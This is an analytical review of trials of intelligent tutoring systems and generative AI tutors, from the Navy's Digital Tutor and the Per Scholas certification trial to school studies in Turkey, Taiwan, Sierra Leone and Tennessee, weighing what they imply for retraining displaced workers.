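A test given right after training costs the least and is the easiest to misread. In the slide experiment, the groups performed similarly after ten minutes, and in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the method that later proved worse was ahead after five. A provider that tests people only on the last day of the course could pick the tutor that leaves them with less lasting skill.

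Giving all four tests to the same people creates another problem, since a test is itself retrieval practice. If Denise takes the immediate test, she will probably do better on the delayed one than someone who didn't. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) presents a protocol for measuring what people retain after using AI to check whether online claims are true. The protocol randomly selects who takes the immediate test, so researchers can measure that test's effect separately.

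The protocol randomly assigns people to one of four groups. In the first, the AI gives its verdict straight away. In the second, it shows the evidence and makes people commit to a judgement before it reveals the verdict. The third group checks claims without AI, and the fourth spends the same time on something unrelated. After, for example, 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI.

Trattner distinguishes two quantities. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference in delayed scores between one kind of practice and another. The "tool-removal cost" is the difference between scores with and without the tool soon after practice. A large tool-removal cost may mean only that the tool is good, so it doesn't show that anyone has lost skill. Studies of generative AI need to measure both, because better work with help was accompanied by worse unassisted results in a high-school mathematics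 trial, and AI access reduced mastery in an experiment with programmers learning an unfamiliar library.

Whether an AI tutor appears to build lasting skill can depend on the comparison group. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both score 70% on the delayed test, and people who did no extra practice score 60%. If the AI group had scored 90% with the tool, its carry-over (the share of its advantage with the tool that remains on the delayed test) would be 0 out of 20 points compared with ordinary practice, but 10 out of 30, or 0.33, compared with no practice. An AI company could truthfully advertise the second figure, so a government that could buy textbooks instead should ask for the first.

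Trattner found no advantage in making people judge the evidence before seeing an AI's answer, even though this looks like a desirable difficulty. In the study, 552 American adults practised checking health claims, and 474 of them came back, typically after eight days, to judge new ones without AI. The odds of a correct answer were about 21% lower in the group that judged the evidence first than in the group that saw the AI's answer first, with a plausible range from 38% lower to no difference.

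The same study measured accuracy with and without the AI soon after practice and found gaps of 19 and 28 percentage points. But everyone did the assisted questions first, so tiredness could explain some of each gap. The study also had no group without extra practice, so it can't show how much anyone learned.

Failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't prove they are equally good. Trattner recommends deciding in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and claiming equivalence only if all plausible differences fall within that margin. With a margin of five percentage points, the comparison between the two AI groups was inconclusive.

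## Trials of AI tutors in adult training

Researchers have tested tutoring software for decades, and the average results are good. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 50 controlled evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, an older type of tutoring software that uses an explicit model of the subject. In 46 of them, students who used the tutor scored higher than students in conventional classes. The median effect size was 0.66, enough to lift an average student to about the 75th percentile.

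Many developers had hoped for larger effects. In 1984 Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a human tutor scored two standard deviations above students in ordinary classes, and matching that result became a famous goal for software. But in the two experiments behind his figure, the tutored students also followed a mastery programme with special materials. Students who followed the programme without a tutor gained 1.2 standard deviations, so the tutors added only about 0.8. Kulik and Fletcher found a median effect of 0.40 standard deviations across five reviews of human tutoring.

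A 2014 review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included college studies that compared tutoring software directly with human tutors. In those studies, students who used the software scored 0.25 standard deviations lower. The two figures above favor the software, but they come from different studies with different tests.

VanLehn reviewed the evidence on tutoring in 2011. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* lists the average effect sizes as 0.79 for human tutors, 0.76 for software that helps with each step of a problem and 0.31 for software that responds only to the final answer. Surprisingly, newer systems that give more detailed help within each step averaged only 0.40.

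Kulik and Fletcher think the comparison groups explain this. In several studies of the newer systems, the comparison students read text taken from the tutor's own explanations or watched recordings of other people's sessions. The median effect against these groups was only 0.24. Much of a tutor's advantage over an ordinary class may therefore come from better material. A programme could test this cheaply by giving some learners the tutor's explanations as a booklet.

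Only three of the 50 studies concerned adults learning a job. All three took place in the American military, with 105 participants in total. As late as 2024, the American Institutes for Research, which evaluates education and training, noted that trainers had made little use of tutoring systems for workers.

The review also can't show whether learners kept what they learned. Kulik and Fletcher recorded 15 features of each study, including its country, length and test format, but not the time between the teaching and the test.

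### Why effects shrink on standardised tests

The results depended most on the type of test. The average effect size was 0.73 in the 38 studies that used a local test, written for the course or the study, and 0.13 in the nine that used only standardised tests, such as state exams. An effect of 0.13 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

A tutor may show a larger effect on local tests than on standardised ones because local tests match what it teaches. In an evaluation of an algebra tutor in Pittsburgh, the effect was 0.99 on local tests of problem solving, which the course stressed, and 0.36 on standardised multiple-choice tests, which did not stress problem solving. Both figures come from one study, so differences in how well schools used the tutor can't explain the gap.

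The gap between local and standardised test results may also arise because developers or their supporters sometimes write the local tests and may favour the tutor, even if unintentionally. The Pittsburgh result fits this explanation too. But the same gap appears with teaching methods that don't use software. Mastery learning, for example, had an effect of 0.57 on local tests and 0.29 on standardised ones.

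The studies with standardised tests also tended to be large and to take place in schools. The average effect was 0.78 in studies with up to 80 participants and 0.30 in those with more than 250. The largest study covered 9,840 pupils learning algebra and found an effect of 0.20. When Kulik and Fletcher compared only studies with the same type of test, none of the other features made a clear difference. However, one of the groups had only nine studies, so they could easily have missed a difference.

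They recommend using both types of test, which seems right, but they are too quick to blame the tests when scores on standardised tests are low. An employer's work is like a standardised test in that the tutor's developers didn't design it. The larger figure may be a fair guide if Denise's tutor teaches the faults that a real help desk receives, but the smaller one is probably closer if it teaches a selection of faults that suits the software.

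Poor delivery can also erase the benefit. Kulik and Fletcher left out trials with major breakdowns, so their average describes tutors that more or less worked. In four studies, they compared stronger and weaker delivery of the same system. The median effect was 0.44 with stronger delivery and −0.01 with weaker delivery. In one of these studies, technical faults delayed the tutor's replies by up to a minute on the first day, and students gained almost nothing. After a repair, the effect was 0.31.

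Another of the four studies compared three geometry teachers. The teacher who had used the tutor before walked around the room, helping pupils who were stuck and asking others harder questions, and those classes gained 0.96 standard deviations. The two teachers new to the tutor treated it as a replacement for themselves and marked papers while pupils used it. Their pupils did worse than those in ordinary classes, with an effect of −0.23. Three teachers are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to worry about plans to save money by leaving learners alone with a tutor.

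### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The two largest effects in the review come from the Digital Tutor, which taught work very close to Denise's. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it to teach new Navy recruits to run and repair computer networks. The tutor's developers started with human tutors who were expert both in IT and in one-to-one teaching, and built software that reproduced their methods (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014, *Accelerating Development of Expertise*). The developers wrote the course one segment at a time, tested each on learners and revised it until it worked well enough.

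Recruits practised on the same kinds of systems that the fleet used. The software introduced a concept, set realistic problems that required it, and tracked each recruit's steps. Matuschak writes in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that everyone spent a fixed time on each topic, so faster learners moved on to harder problems in the same topic. Human mentors were always available, and the software called one in when a conversation went beyond what it could handle.

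The final evaluation compared three groups of 12 people. The first had completed the 16-week Digital Tutor course, and the second had spent 35 weeks in classrooms and laboratories. The third consisted of Navy technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whom the Navy had selected for superior performance. Teams of three spent two and a half days troubleshooting faults. Participants also took a four-hour written test, faced an oral review board, and did exercises in security and network design.

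| Test | Digital Tutor against experienced technicians | Digital Tutor against classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Written knowledge test | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Oral review board | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Network design | 0.74 (could be chance) | 1.52 |
| Security | −0.97 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) |

Fletcher and Morrison report these effect sizes, where a positive number favours the Digital Tutor. Its graduates also took fewer unnecessary steps and did less harm to the systems they were repairing.

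The exact numbers deserve little weight, because an effect size becomes very large when people within each group have similar scores, and 12 people in teams of three make only four teams. But the direction of the result is hard to dismiss, because the classroom graduates had trained for more than twice as long and the technicians had years of practice. An earlier evaluation with 40 sailors, which compared eight weeks of the tutor with 17 weeks in class, found an average effect of 1.97. The tests also resembled the real job, so they are better evidence of useful skill than a multiple-choice exam.

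Air Force technicians who spent 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock, an older fault-finding tutor, improved on rare and difficult faults about as much as they would have in four years at work. A tutor can give daily practice on rare faults that a technician may not see for months at work.

The security exercise may show why the Digital Tutor worked elsewhere. The developers couldn't find a suitable human tutor for that topic, so the recruits learned much of it from lectures, and their advantage disappeared. Fletcher and Morrison suggest that the lack of a human tutor explains the poor result. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one exercise, and security may be harder to learn without experience.

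Reading ability explained about 25% of the variation in IT knowledge among the classroom graduates, but little of it among those who used the tutor. If this holds in larger groups, similar tutors could help displaced workers who struggle with textbooks.

The recruits took all of these tests at the end of the course, so the results don't measure how much they remembered six months later. The recruits also weren't displaced workers. They had a salary, a fixed timetable and a guaranteed posting, while Denise has to study at home and then persuade someone to hire her.

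A version of the tutor for veterans was closer to Denise's situation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fletcher and Morrison worked, reports that the Veterans Administration used it to prepare five groups of 20 veterans for civilian IT jobs. The number who found work would be weak evidence of the tutor's effect unless evaluators also followed similar veterans who hadn't taken the course. Matuschak quotes one graduate of a later commercial version, who started in desktop support at $27 an hour, with no benefits, and now earns about $140,000 in cybersecurity. People who succeed like this are more likely to write about it online, so Denise can infer little about her own chances from his or her story.

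Despite these strong results, the Digital Tutor didn't become a standard way to train people for IT, probably in part because of its cost. According to Matuschak, Acuitus, the company that appears to have built it, received more than $50 million from American government agencies, though not all of that may have gone into this course. A $50 million course would cost $50,000 per learner if 1,000 people took it, and $500 if 100,000 did. A tutor like this makes financial sense only if many people are learning the same job, and IT changes quickly enough that much of the course would need rewriting.

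Other developers also couldn't copy the Acuitus tutor. Matuschak found the published descriptions too thin to build on, and Fletcher's later papers mostly repeat the first. Acuitus went on to sell IT training, mainly for veterans, and some of its former team members started a company that seems to focus on early mathematics.

Generative AI could make it cheaper to write explanations and hold conversations, but it doesn't remove the need for expert teachers or for testing every segment on learners, which seem to have been the important parts of the method.

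### The Per Scholas trial

The best evidence on civilian retraining comes from a much cheaper tutor. Per Scholas, an American charity, trains adults for IT jobs for free, and its programmes raise earnings, according to *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*. Its IT Support course lasts 12 weeks and prepares people for CompTIA A+, an industry certificate that requires passing two exams. About half of its learners have no qualification beyond a high school diploma.

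Learners often struggle with scenario questions, which describe a realistic problem and combine material from several lessons. Each exam has five or six of them. The American Institutes for Research and the University of Memphis therefore built a tutor that coaches learners through these questions.

In the prototype that Cade and colleagues describe, two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, appear beside each question. When the learner answers incorrectly, the fellow student agrees with the answer, and the tutor corrects the fellow student. The designers hoped this would make correction less discouraging. They put the cost at about $0.90 per question for each user, however often that person returned to it.

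American Institutes for Research's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* reports on a trial of an AI tutor with 2,543 learners in 134 cohorts. Learners with access to the tutor were 25% more likely to earn their CompTIA certificate within a month of the course ending. Access had no effect on how many learners completed the course or earned additional certificates.

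This trial is large for the field, but its effective sample is smaller than the number of learners enrolled. The plan was to assign the tutor by course section. Learners in one section share an instructor, so their results tend to be similar and each person adds less information. The average cohort had 19 learners. If 5% of the variation in results lies between cohorts, the standard correction divides the sample by 1.9 (1 + 18 × 0.05), which leaves the equivalent of about 1,340 independent people. With half of them in each group, the estimated difference in certification rates would have a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

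It is hard to judge how big an improvement 25% is because the institute's summary doesn't give the certification rate without the tutor. The tutor would have raised a rate of 40% to 50%, or a rate of 60% to 75%. *Boosting Readiness for Tech Careers with Intelligent Tutoring*, also from the American Institutes for Research, gives Per Scholas's usual certification rate as 80%. That can't be the comparison group's rate, because a 25% increase would mean that every learner with access earned the certificate within a month. The 80% figure probably counts only graduates or allows learners more time.

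Nearly half of the learners with access to the tutor never opened it, as leaders from the two organisations acknowledge in Work Shift's *What We Got Wrong (and Right) about Bringing AI into Workforce Training*. They found that learners preferred tools they already knew, though they weren't opposed to the tutor. The course began after ChatGPT's release, so those tools may well have included chatbots. If so, the comparison group probably used chatbots too, and the trial measured what a specialised tutor adds to chatbots.

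People who used the tutor opened it about six times, for an average of 22 minutes each time, or a little over two hours in total during a 12-week course. They described it as a useful addition to their classes and wanted more modules.

Learners may be more likely to use a tool if instructors make it part of the course. Per Scholas later piloted an AI career coach, and cites research showing that building such coaching into training can improve learners' engagement and certification results. The same may not hold for an exam tutor, which serves a different purpose, but using the tutor in class seems more promising than sending more reminders about an optional one.

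The institute expected results on employment and earnings in May 2026 but did not appear to have published any by early December. It also planned to study 150 former learners using the tutor in a course for people who failed and want to try again. That study relies on interviews and records, so it may explain why people fail but can't measure how much the tutor helps them.

### From the effect of the offer to the effect on users

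The 25% is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the people who never opened the tutor. The effect on users comes from the same division as in the example of the laid-off agents, done in percentage points:

Effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used it

"Nearly half" of those with access never used the tutor, so about 55% may have used it. Even with that figure, the answer depends on the rate in the comparison group, which is unknown.

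| Certified without access | Certified with access | Effect of the offer | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 18 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 23 points |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 27 points |

The first assumption behind the division is that access made no difference to people who never opened the tutor. This could be wrong if users explained to classmates what they had learned, or if instructors whose courses included the tutor spent more time on scenario questions. Non-users would then account for some of the gain, and the figures in the last column would be too high.

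The second assumption is that nobody in the comparison group used the tutor. This is probably close to true because Per Scholas controlled access, but a learner could have borrowed a friend's login. If some did, the real effect on users would be larger than the table shows.

The trial's result also depends on its definition of use, which includes anyone who opened the tutor once. If people who looked at one question and left gained nothing, the regular users must have gained more than the average. But the trial can't show how much more, because the number of times people used the tutor wasn't randomized.

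Dividing the 25% by 0.55 gives the correct increase in users' chance of certification, 45%, only if users would have done exactly as well as everyone else without the tutor. In the middle row, if users would have reached 60% on their own because they study harder, the tutor would have raised their rate to about 83%, an increase of 38%.

The calculation also limits the missing comparison rate to about 69% if users were average, and to less if they were stronger than average. If 70% of the comparison group had earned the certificate, the offer would have added 17.5 points and the effect on users would be 32 points. That would raise average users from 70% to 102%, which is impossible.

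Even the smallest effect in the table is surprisingly large for two hours of practice. Many learners may have been close to the pass mark, and the tutor may have worked on the kinds of questions that kept them below it. It may also have given people the confidence to book the exams sooner.

A government deciding whether to buy the tutor can also use the effect of offering it to estimate a rough cost per extra certificate. Suppose the full tutor has 30 questions, which would cost $27 per learner at the prototype's price. If access raises certification by 12.5 percentage points, eight learners need access for each extra certificate, at a total cost of $216. Even several times that amount would be cheap. Persuading more people to use the tutor might improve results further, but those who need persuading may gain less than those who use it on their own.

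### What a certification exam measures

The CompTIA exams are better evidence of unassisted skill than a tutor's own mastery estimate or a quiz written by its developers. Candidates take the exams without the tutor, and neither Per Scholas nor the researchers set the questions or the pass mark.

The designers modelled the tutor's questions on the exams, down to their wording and style, so the exams aren't quite as independent as the tests on which other tutors did poorly. Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the format, which won't help a worker when a colleague says only that "the internet is broken". To separate familiarity from skill, researchers could ask both groups to diagnose faults on a real machine, as the Navy did.

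Another problem is that learners counted as successes only if they booked, took and passed both exams within a month of finishing the course. A tutor that led people to take the exams earlier would raise the success rate even if it taught them nothing, and the comparison group might catch up by the third month. Getting certified sooner has some value to a person without a wage, but it isn't the same as knowing more. The certification rate after six months and the pass rate among people who took the exams would help to show whether the tutor taught people more or only led them to take the exams sooner.

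A pass rate also doesn't show how much people improved. If everyone took the exams, scores followed a bell curve and half of the comparison group passed, average scores would have to rise by only about 0.32 standard deviations to raise the pass rate from 50% to 62.5%. For users, the equivalent would be about 0.6, close to the median in Kulik and Fletcher's review. The result is therefore believable, but "25% more likely" makes the gain in knowledge sound larger than it is. Many of the extra people who passed may have moved from just below the pass mark to just above it.

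An exam taken within a month of the course is also a poor measure of lasting skill. Of the four tests that separate learning from reliance, it is closest to the immediate one. Neither the exam nor the certificate can show whether someone could still fix a DNS fault after a six-month job search.

The certificate may help workers get a job even if the skill fades, because employers use it to choose whom to interview. The American Institutes for Research reports that certified Per Scholas graduates are about 72% more likely to find a job within four months than graduates without a certificate. Part of that gap must come from greater ability and persistence, which would have helped the certified graduates even without the certificate.

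If 40% of uncertified graduates find work within four months, about 69% of certified graduates do, a gap of 29 points. Even on the generous assumption that the certificate causes the whole gap, a tutor that gets certificates to an extra 12.5% of learners would raise employment by about 3.6 points (0.125 × 29). The trial's margin of error on employment would be about 5 points, so the trial could easily miss an effect of that size. If the overdue results show no clear gain in jobs, that won't prove that the extra certificates were worthless.

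## Trials of generative AI with school and university students

The best evidence on how chatbots affect learning comes from schools and universities, where researchers can decide which students get which tool and then test all of them without the tools. The Per Scholas trial can't show this effect because both groups could probably use a chatbot.

### An open chatbot and a restrained tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes the best-known trial, held in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 maths classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

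The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. The second group had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was told to help solve the current problem. The third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was told to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

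| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 | – |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 | −0.39 |
| Restrained tutor | 65 | 32 | −0.01 |

The scores are out of 100 and combine the control average with each tool's estimated effect. The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The restrained tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its pupils did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook. The margins of error are wide. The plausible effect on exam scores ranges from a 3% to a 30% loss for the open chatbot, and from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7% for the tutor.

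Pupils who used GPT Base more likely did poorly on the exam because they copied answers without following the solutions than because the model made mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?", the most common message from its users, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered scores on the practice problem but did not clearly affect scores on the matching exam problem. Pupils also copied its arithmetic errors about as readily as its reasoning errors, though they could have caught the arithmetic errors fairly easily.

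Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so an open chatbot would now raise practice scores by more. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, about the same as the tutor, and lowered exam scores by an estimated 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The exact figure of 17% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of today's chatbots, but the gap between practice and exam scores would probably be even larger.

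The pupils didn't notice this gap. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its answer key, so it isn't certain which one prevented the harm, although the analysis of errors suggests it was the hints. Students also took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it didn't measure how well the skill lasted. The slide and recall experiments showed that methods that look equal after a few minutes can differ after two days.

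### Letting software choose the problems

Some of the same researchers then gave every student the same chatbot and varied the practice problems. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,047 students from ten Taipei high schools enrolled in the five-month Python course. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose one of four difficulty levels for each problem.

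Standard knowledge tracing would have worked badly here because a beginner's program rarely runs on the first try, often due to a typing error. The tutor would have recorded repeated failures and never credited the student with learning anything. The new algorithm used a language model to estimate how many serious attempts a student had made. It also rated the student's conversations with the chatbot, giving more credit for asking what a line of code did than for asking for the answer.

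Students took the final exam on paper, in person and without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The exam covered five months of work, including some material that students had first practised long before, so it is better evidence of retention than the Turkish exam.

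Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling. This conversion assumes that a student normally improves by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in a year, and Chung told The Hechinger Report that it was "not a perfect estimate". The gain itself could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.3 standard deviations.

Both groups finished about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent about an hour on each module, while the fixed group spent half an hour or less. The researchers attribute almost all of the gain to this extra effort. They didn't randomise effort, so they can't prove it caused the gain, but the explanation is plausible. Getting people to work for longer is useful, though Denise may not have the extra half-hour if she is looking after children and applying for jobs.

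This trial can't show whether the chatbot helped, because every student had it.

### Three favourable results

One of the most impressive results for AI tutoring comes from a Harvard trial described in The Hechinger Report. Fewer than 200 undergraduates in an introductory physics course took part. Half of them learned one topic from an AI tutor in their rooms while the rest went to class, and the following week they swapped. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor than in class, and in less time.

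The class was a fairly strong comparison. Gregory Kestin, who teaches the course and built the tutor, has students solve problems together and gives them feedback, and he tried to reproduce this method in the software. The tutor had the correct solutions, wrote only a few sentences at a time, and revealed one step per message.

The Harvard tutor may have done so much better than the Turkish one partly because it introduced the topic, and beginners often gain from a clear explanation. In the Turkish trial, a teacher had already taught the topic and the AI helped with practice. Kestin thinks the best use is to prepare students for class, and his early impression was that the Harvard tutor helped with basic homework problems but not advanced ones. If this holds in IT support, an AI tutor would be good at teaching Denise what DNS is and less good at teaching her to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

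The trial covered only two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, and the tests came at the end of each session. Staff scheduled the AI sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the result is little evidence of whether students would use the tutor on their own.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives more detailed results from the British maths platform where human tutors checked LearnLM's messages. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. After a wrong answer, 91 always received a written hint, and the other 74 went into a live chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. Everyone then tried the same question again.

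| Help after a mistake | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human approval | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic attracted the most attention, but it is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its lead over written hints is more certain, but it shrank from about 28 points on the original question to 10 on the next topic, so most of the immediate advantage did not transfer. Pupils could start the next topic as soon as they had finished the last one, so the trial did not test retention over weeks.

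Google also ran a trial in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes spent two of their four weekly lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that asks guiding questions. Over about eight weeks, these classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than classes with ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

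This is a large effect for such a short programme, but its plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, because the researchers randomised only 48 classes. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, 1,637 pupils took the final test, but only 1,423 had complete data. Google sells the product, and the test came at the end of the programme, so an independent repeat with a later test would be valuable.

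The teachers planned each lesson, wrote opening questions for the chatbot, had pupils share a device in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, far less often than the Turkish pupils did with GPT Base. Having a partner and a teacher in the room may have discouraged copying as much as the software did.

Pupils who started out stronger in maths also gained more. The Python result was the reverse, with beginners doing best, so it's hard to predict who will benefit most from a tutor.

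### Khanmigo and practice without a chatbot

The comparison classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, so we can't tell the chatbot's effect from that of everything that came with it, such as tablets and work in pairs. A longer American trial suggests that the chatbot itself may add little.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils in the programme did Khan Academy exercises during their daily remedial maths sessions, with Khanmigo set to coach them rather than give answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

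Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy practice without AI has produced similar gains. This is the most important result for anyone deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, but it doesn't come from a direct comparison. The registered plan, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (Oreopoulos, 2026), was to randomise whole year groups and give Khanmigo to every pupil in the programme, with no group doing the same exercises without it.

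In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises a larger figure, the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That figure is relevant to a pupil who will do the work, but the smaller intention-to-treat effect is the better guide for a government buying access.

The low figure may have more to do with how little pupils used the tutor than with its quality. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat, an American education news site, reports that many pupils also sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

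A second trial in the same district, Hamilton County, included the missing comparison. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 pupils a single maths assignment on a practice platform. The software randomly assigned which pupils had an AI tutor beside the exercises, and also which pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, a simple mastery rule. About a week later, everyone took a short test.

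The mastery rule made pupils attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, and they were 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. But on its own it didn't clearly raise scores a week later, so a programme's count of "units mastered" can rise without a clear gain in what pupils remember.

Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly but recovered better from mistakes. Among pupils who had to follow the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise, roughly as much as the practice itself added. A plausible reason is that a pupil who gets one answer from the AI still has to solve the next two problems, and so has a reason to understand the explanation. However, the result is only marginally significant and comes from one of several comparisons, so it could easily be chance.

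### What remains after weeks or a year

Longer follow-ups are rare. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed 89 American university students for seven weeks of a statistics course. All the students first attempted questions with an AI that withheld the solutions, and then received the same instruction. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of follow-up practice, each with the same number of sessions.

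The first group answered questions that the AI adapted to their earlier mistakes, and averaged 78 on the final test. The second group answered a fixed set of questions without feedback and averaged 75. The third group could ask the AI whatever they liked and averaged 67. The 11-point difference between the first and third groups is statistically significant, but the other differences could be due to chance.

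This fits the evidence that recalling material works better than rereading it. Free use is the closest of the three to how Denise would probably use a chatbot at home. But scores on an equivalent test at the start barely predicted final scores, which suggests that the 14-question test was a noisy measure. The researchers also excluded students who hadn't followed the procedures, leaving groups of 27, 28 and 34. If the groups started out equal in size, the exclusions may have removed more of the weaker students from the more demanding practice. And since everyone used AI throughout, the study can't show that practice with AI works better than practice without it.

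The ALEKS records cover far more students but offer less control. College students sped up on problems they could paste into a chatbot, and their results on supervised review questions got worse. Rismanchian and colleagues also found that, relative to graph problems, time on word problems fell by 31% among high-school pupils, slightly more than among college students. It fell by only 9% among middle-school pupils and showed no detectable change among ten-year-olds. The most likely reason is that older students have more freedom to open a chatbot while they study. If so, adults studying at home may copy answers at least as much.

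Answers to the review questions are more convincing evidence than ordinary test results, because the software chose the questions at random rather than by its estimate of what the student knew. But there were only 6,698 answers, so the size of the decline is very uncertain.

One year is a more realistic interval for someone who has to finish a course, look for work and settle into a job. *An Evaluation of the Air Tutors Program* (Fong, Chen-Gaddini and Huang, 2026) tested whether online maths lessons with human tutors produced lasting gains in one Colorado district and one Texas district. A year after the lessons ended, 926 tutored pupils scored 0.035 standard deviations lower on state tests than similar untutored pupils, a difference that could be due to chance. Pupils who had at least 24 hours of tutoring also did no better than their matches.

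Fong and colleagues conclude that the short-term benefits didn't last, but their earlier results suggest that the tutoring may have taught things the follow-up tests didn't measure. Pupils with at least 24 hours of tutoring had gained on the districts' own tests, but not on the state tests taken at the end of the tutoring year. The follow-up used only state tests, on which these pupils had shown no gain in the first place. Older tutoring software also did better on local tests than on standardised ones.

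The study also matched pupils instead of randomising them, so the tutored group may have been struggling in ways the records missed. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that an AI tutor as good as a human one will produce lasting gains.

### Scheduled time does not guarantee use

A programme might pay someone to encourage pupils who ignore an AI tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 355 children learning to read in two American school districts. All were supposed to use an AI reading platform for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some worked alone, while others worked in small groups with a human tutor who motivated them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

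Among children working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Including those children, average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The platform's provider says benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

The human tutors helped only a little, adding about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, or about 22 and 98 minutes over the whole study. The children read 71% and 80% more stories, but their reading scores didn't improve. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson concluded about AI tutoring that "we never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out".

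The tutors spent up to half of each session on conversation, and in one district the tutors were middle-school pupils. A trained adult who spent the whole session on the software might achieve more. But scheduled sessions alone were clearly not enough, and the children who used the platform tended to be the stronger students.

In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69% of pupils reached the intended 12 hours. The obvious difference is that the teacher built the lesson around the chatbot, so a pupil couldn't easily skip it.

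### What carries over to displaced workers

There are good reasons to think Denise would do better than many of the school students and Harvard undergraduates in these trials. She chose the course and needs the job. The Taiwanese students also volunteered, for a certificate they could use in university applications, and the beginners among them gained most. At Per Scholas, adults seem to have gained a great deal from only about two hours with the tutor.

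Adults can learn from help written by an AI. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, recruited 274 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Those who practised maths problems with hints from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and human-written ones could be due to chance. But the hints were prepared in advance, which makes them closer to a worked example than to a conversation. The participants were also already taking part in a study, so the results don't show whether laid-off workers would open the tutor after a day of job applications.

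The main difficulty is that the favourable trials controlled conditions that a retraining programme usually can't. Staff watched the Turkish classrooms to keep pupils off other websites, Harvard supervised its students over Zoom, and the Python platform disabled copying and pasting. Denise studies alone and can open any chatbot in another tab, and nearly half of the Per Scholas learners with access never opened their tutor. There is therefore less reason to expect the same gains for her, but the warning about open chatbots still applies, because a learner in a hurry can copy from any chatbot that gives answers.

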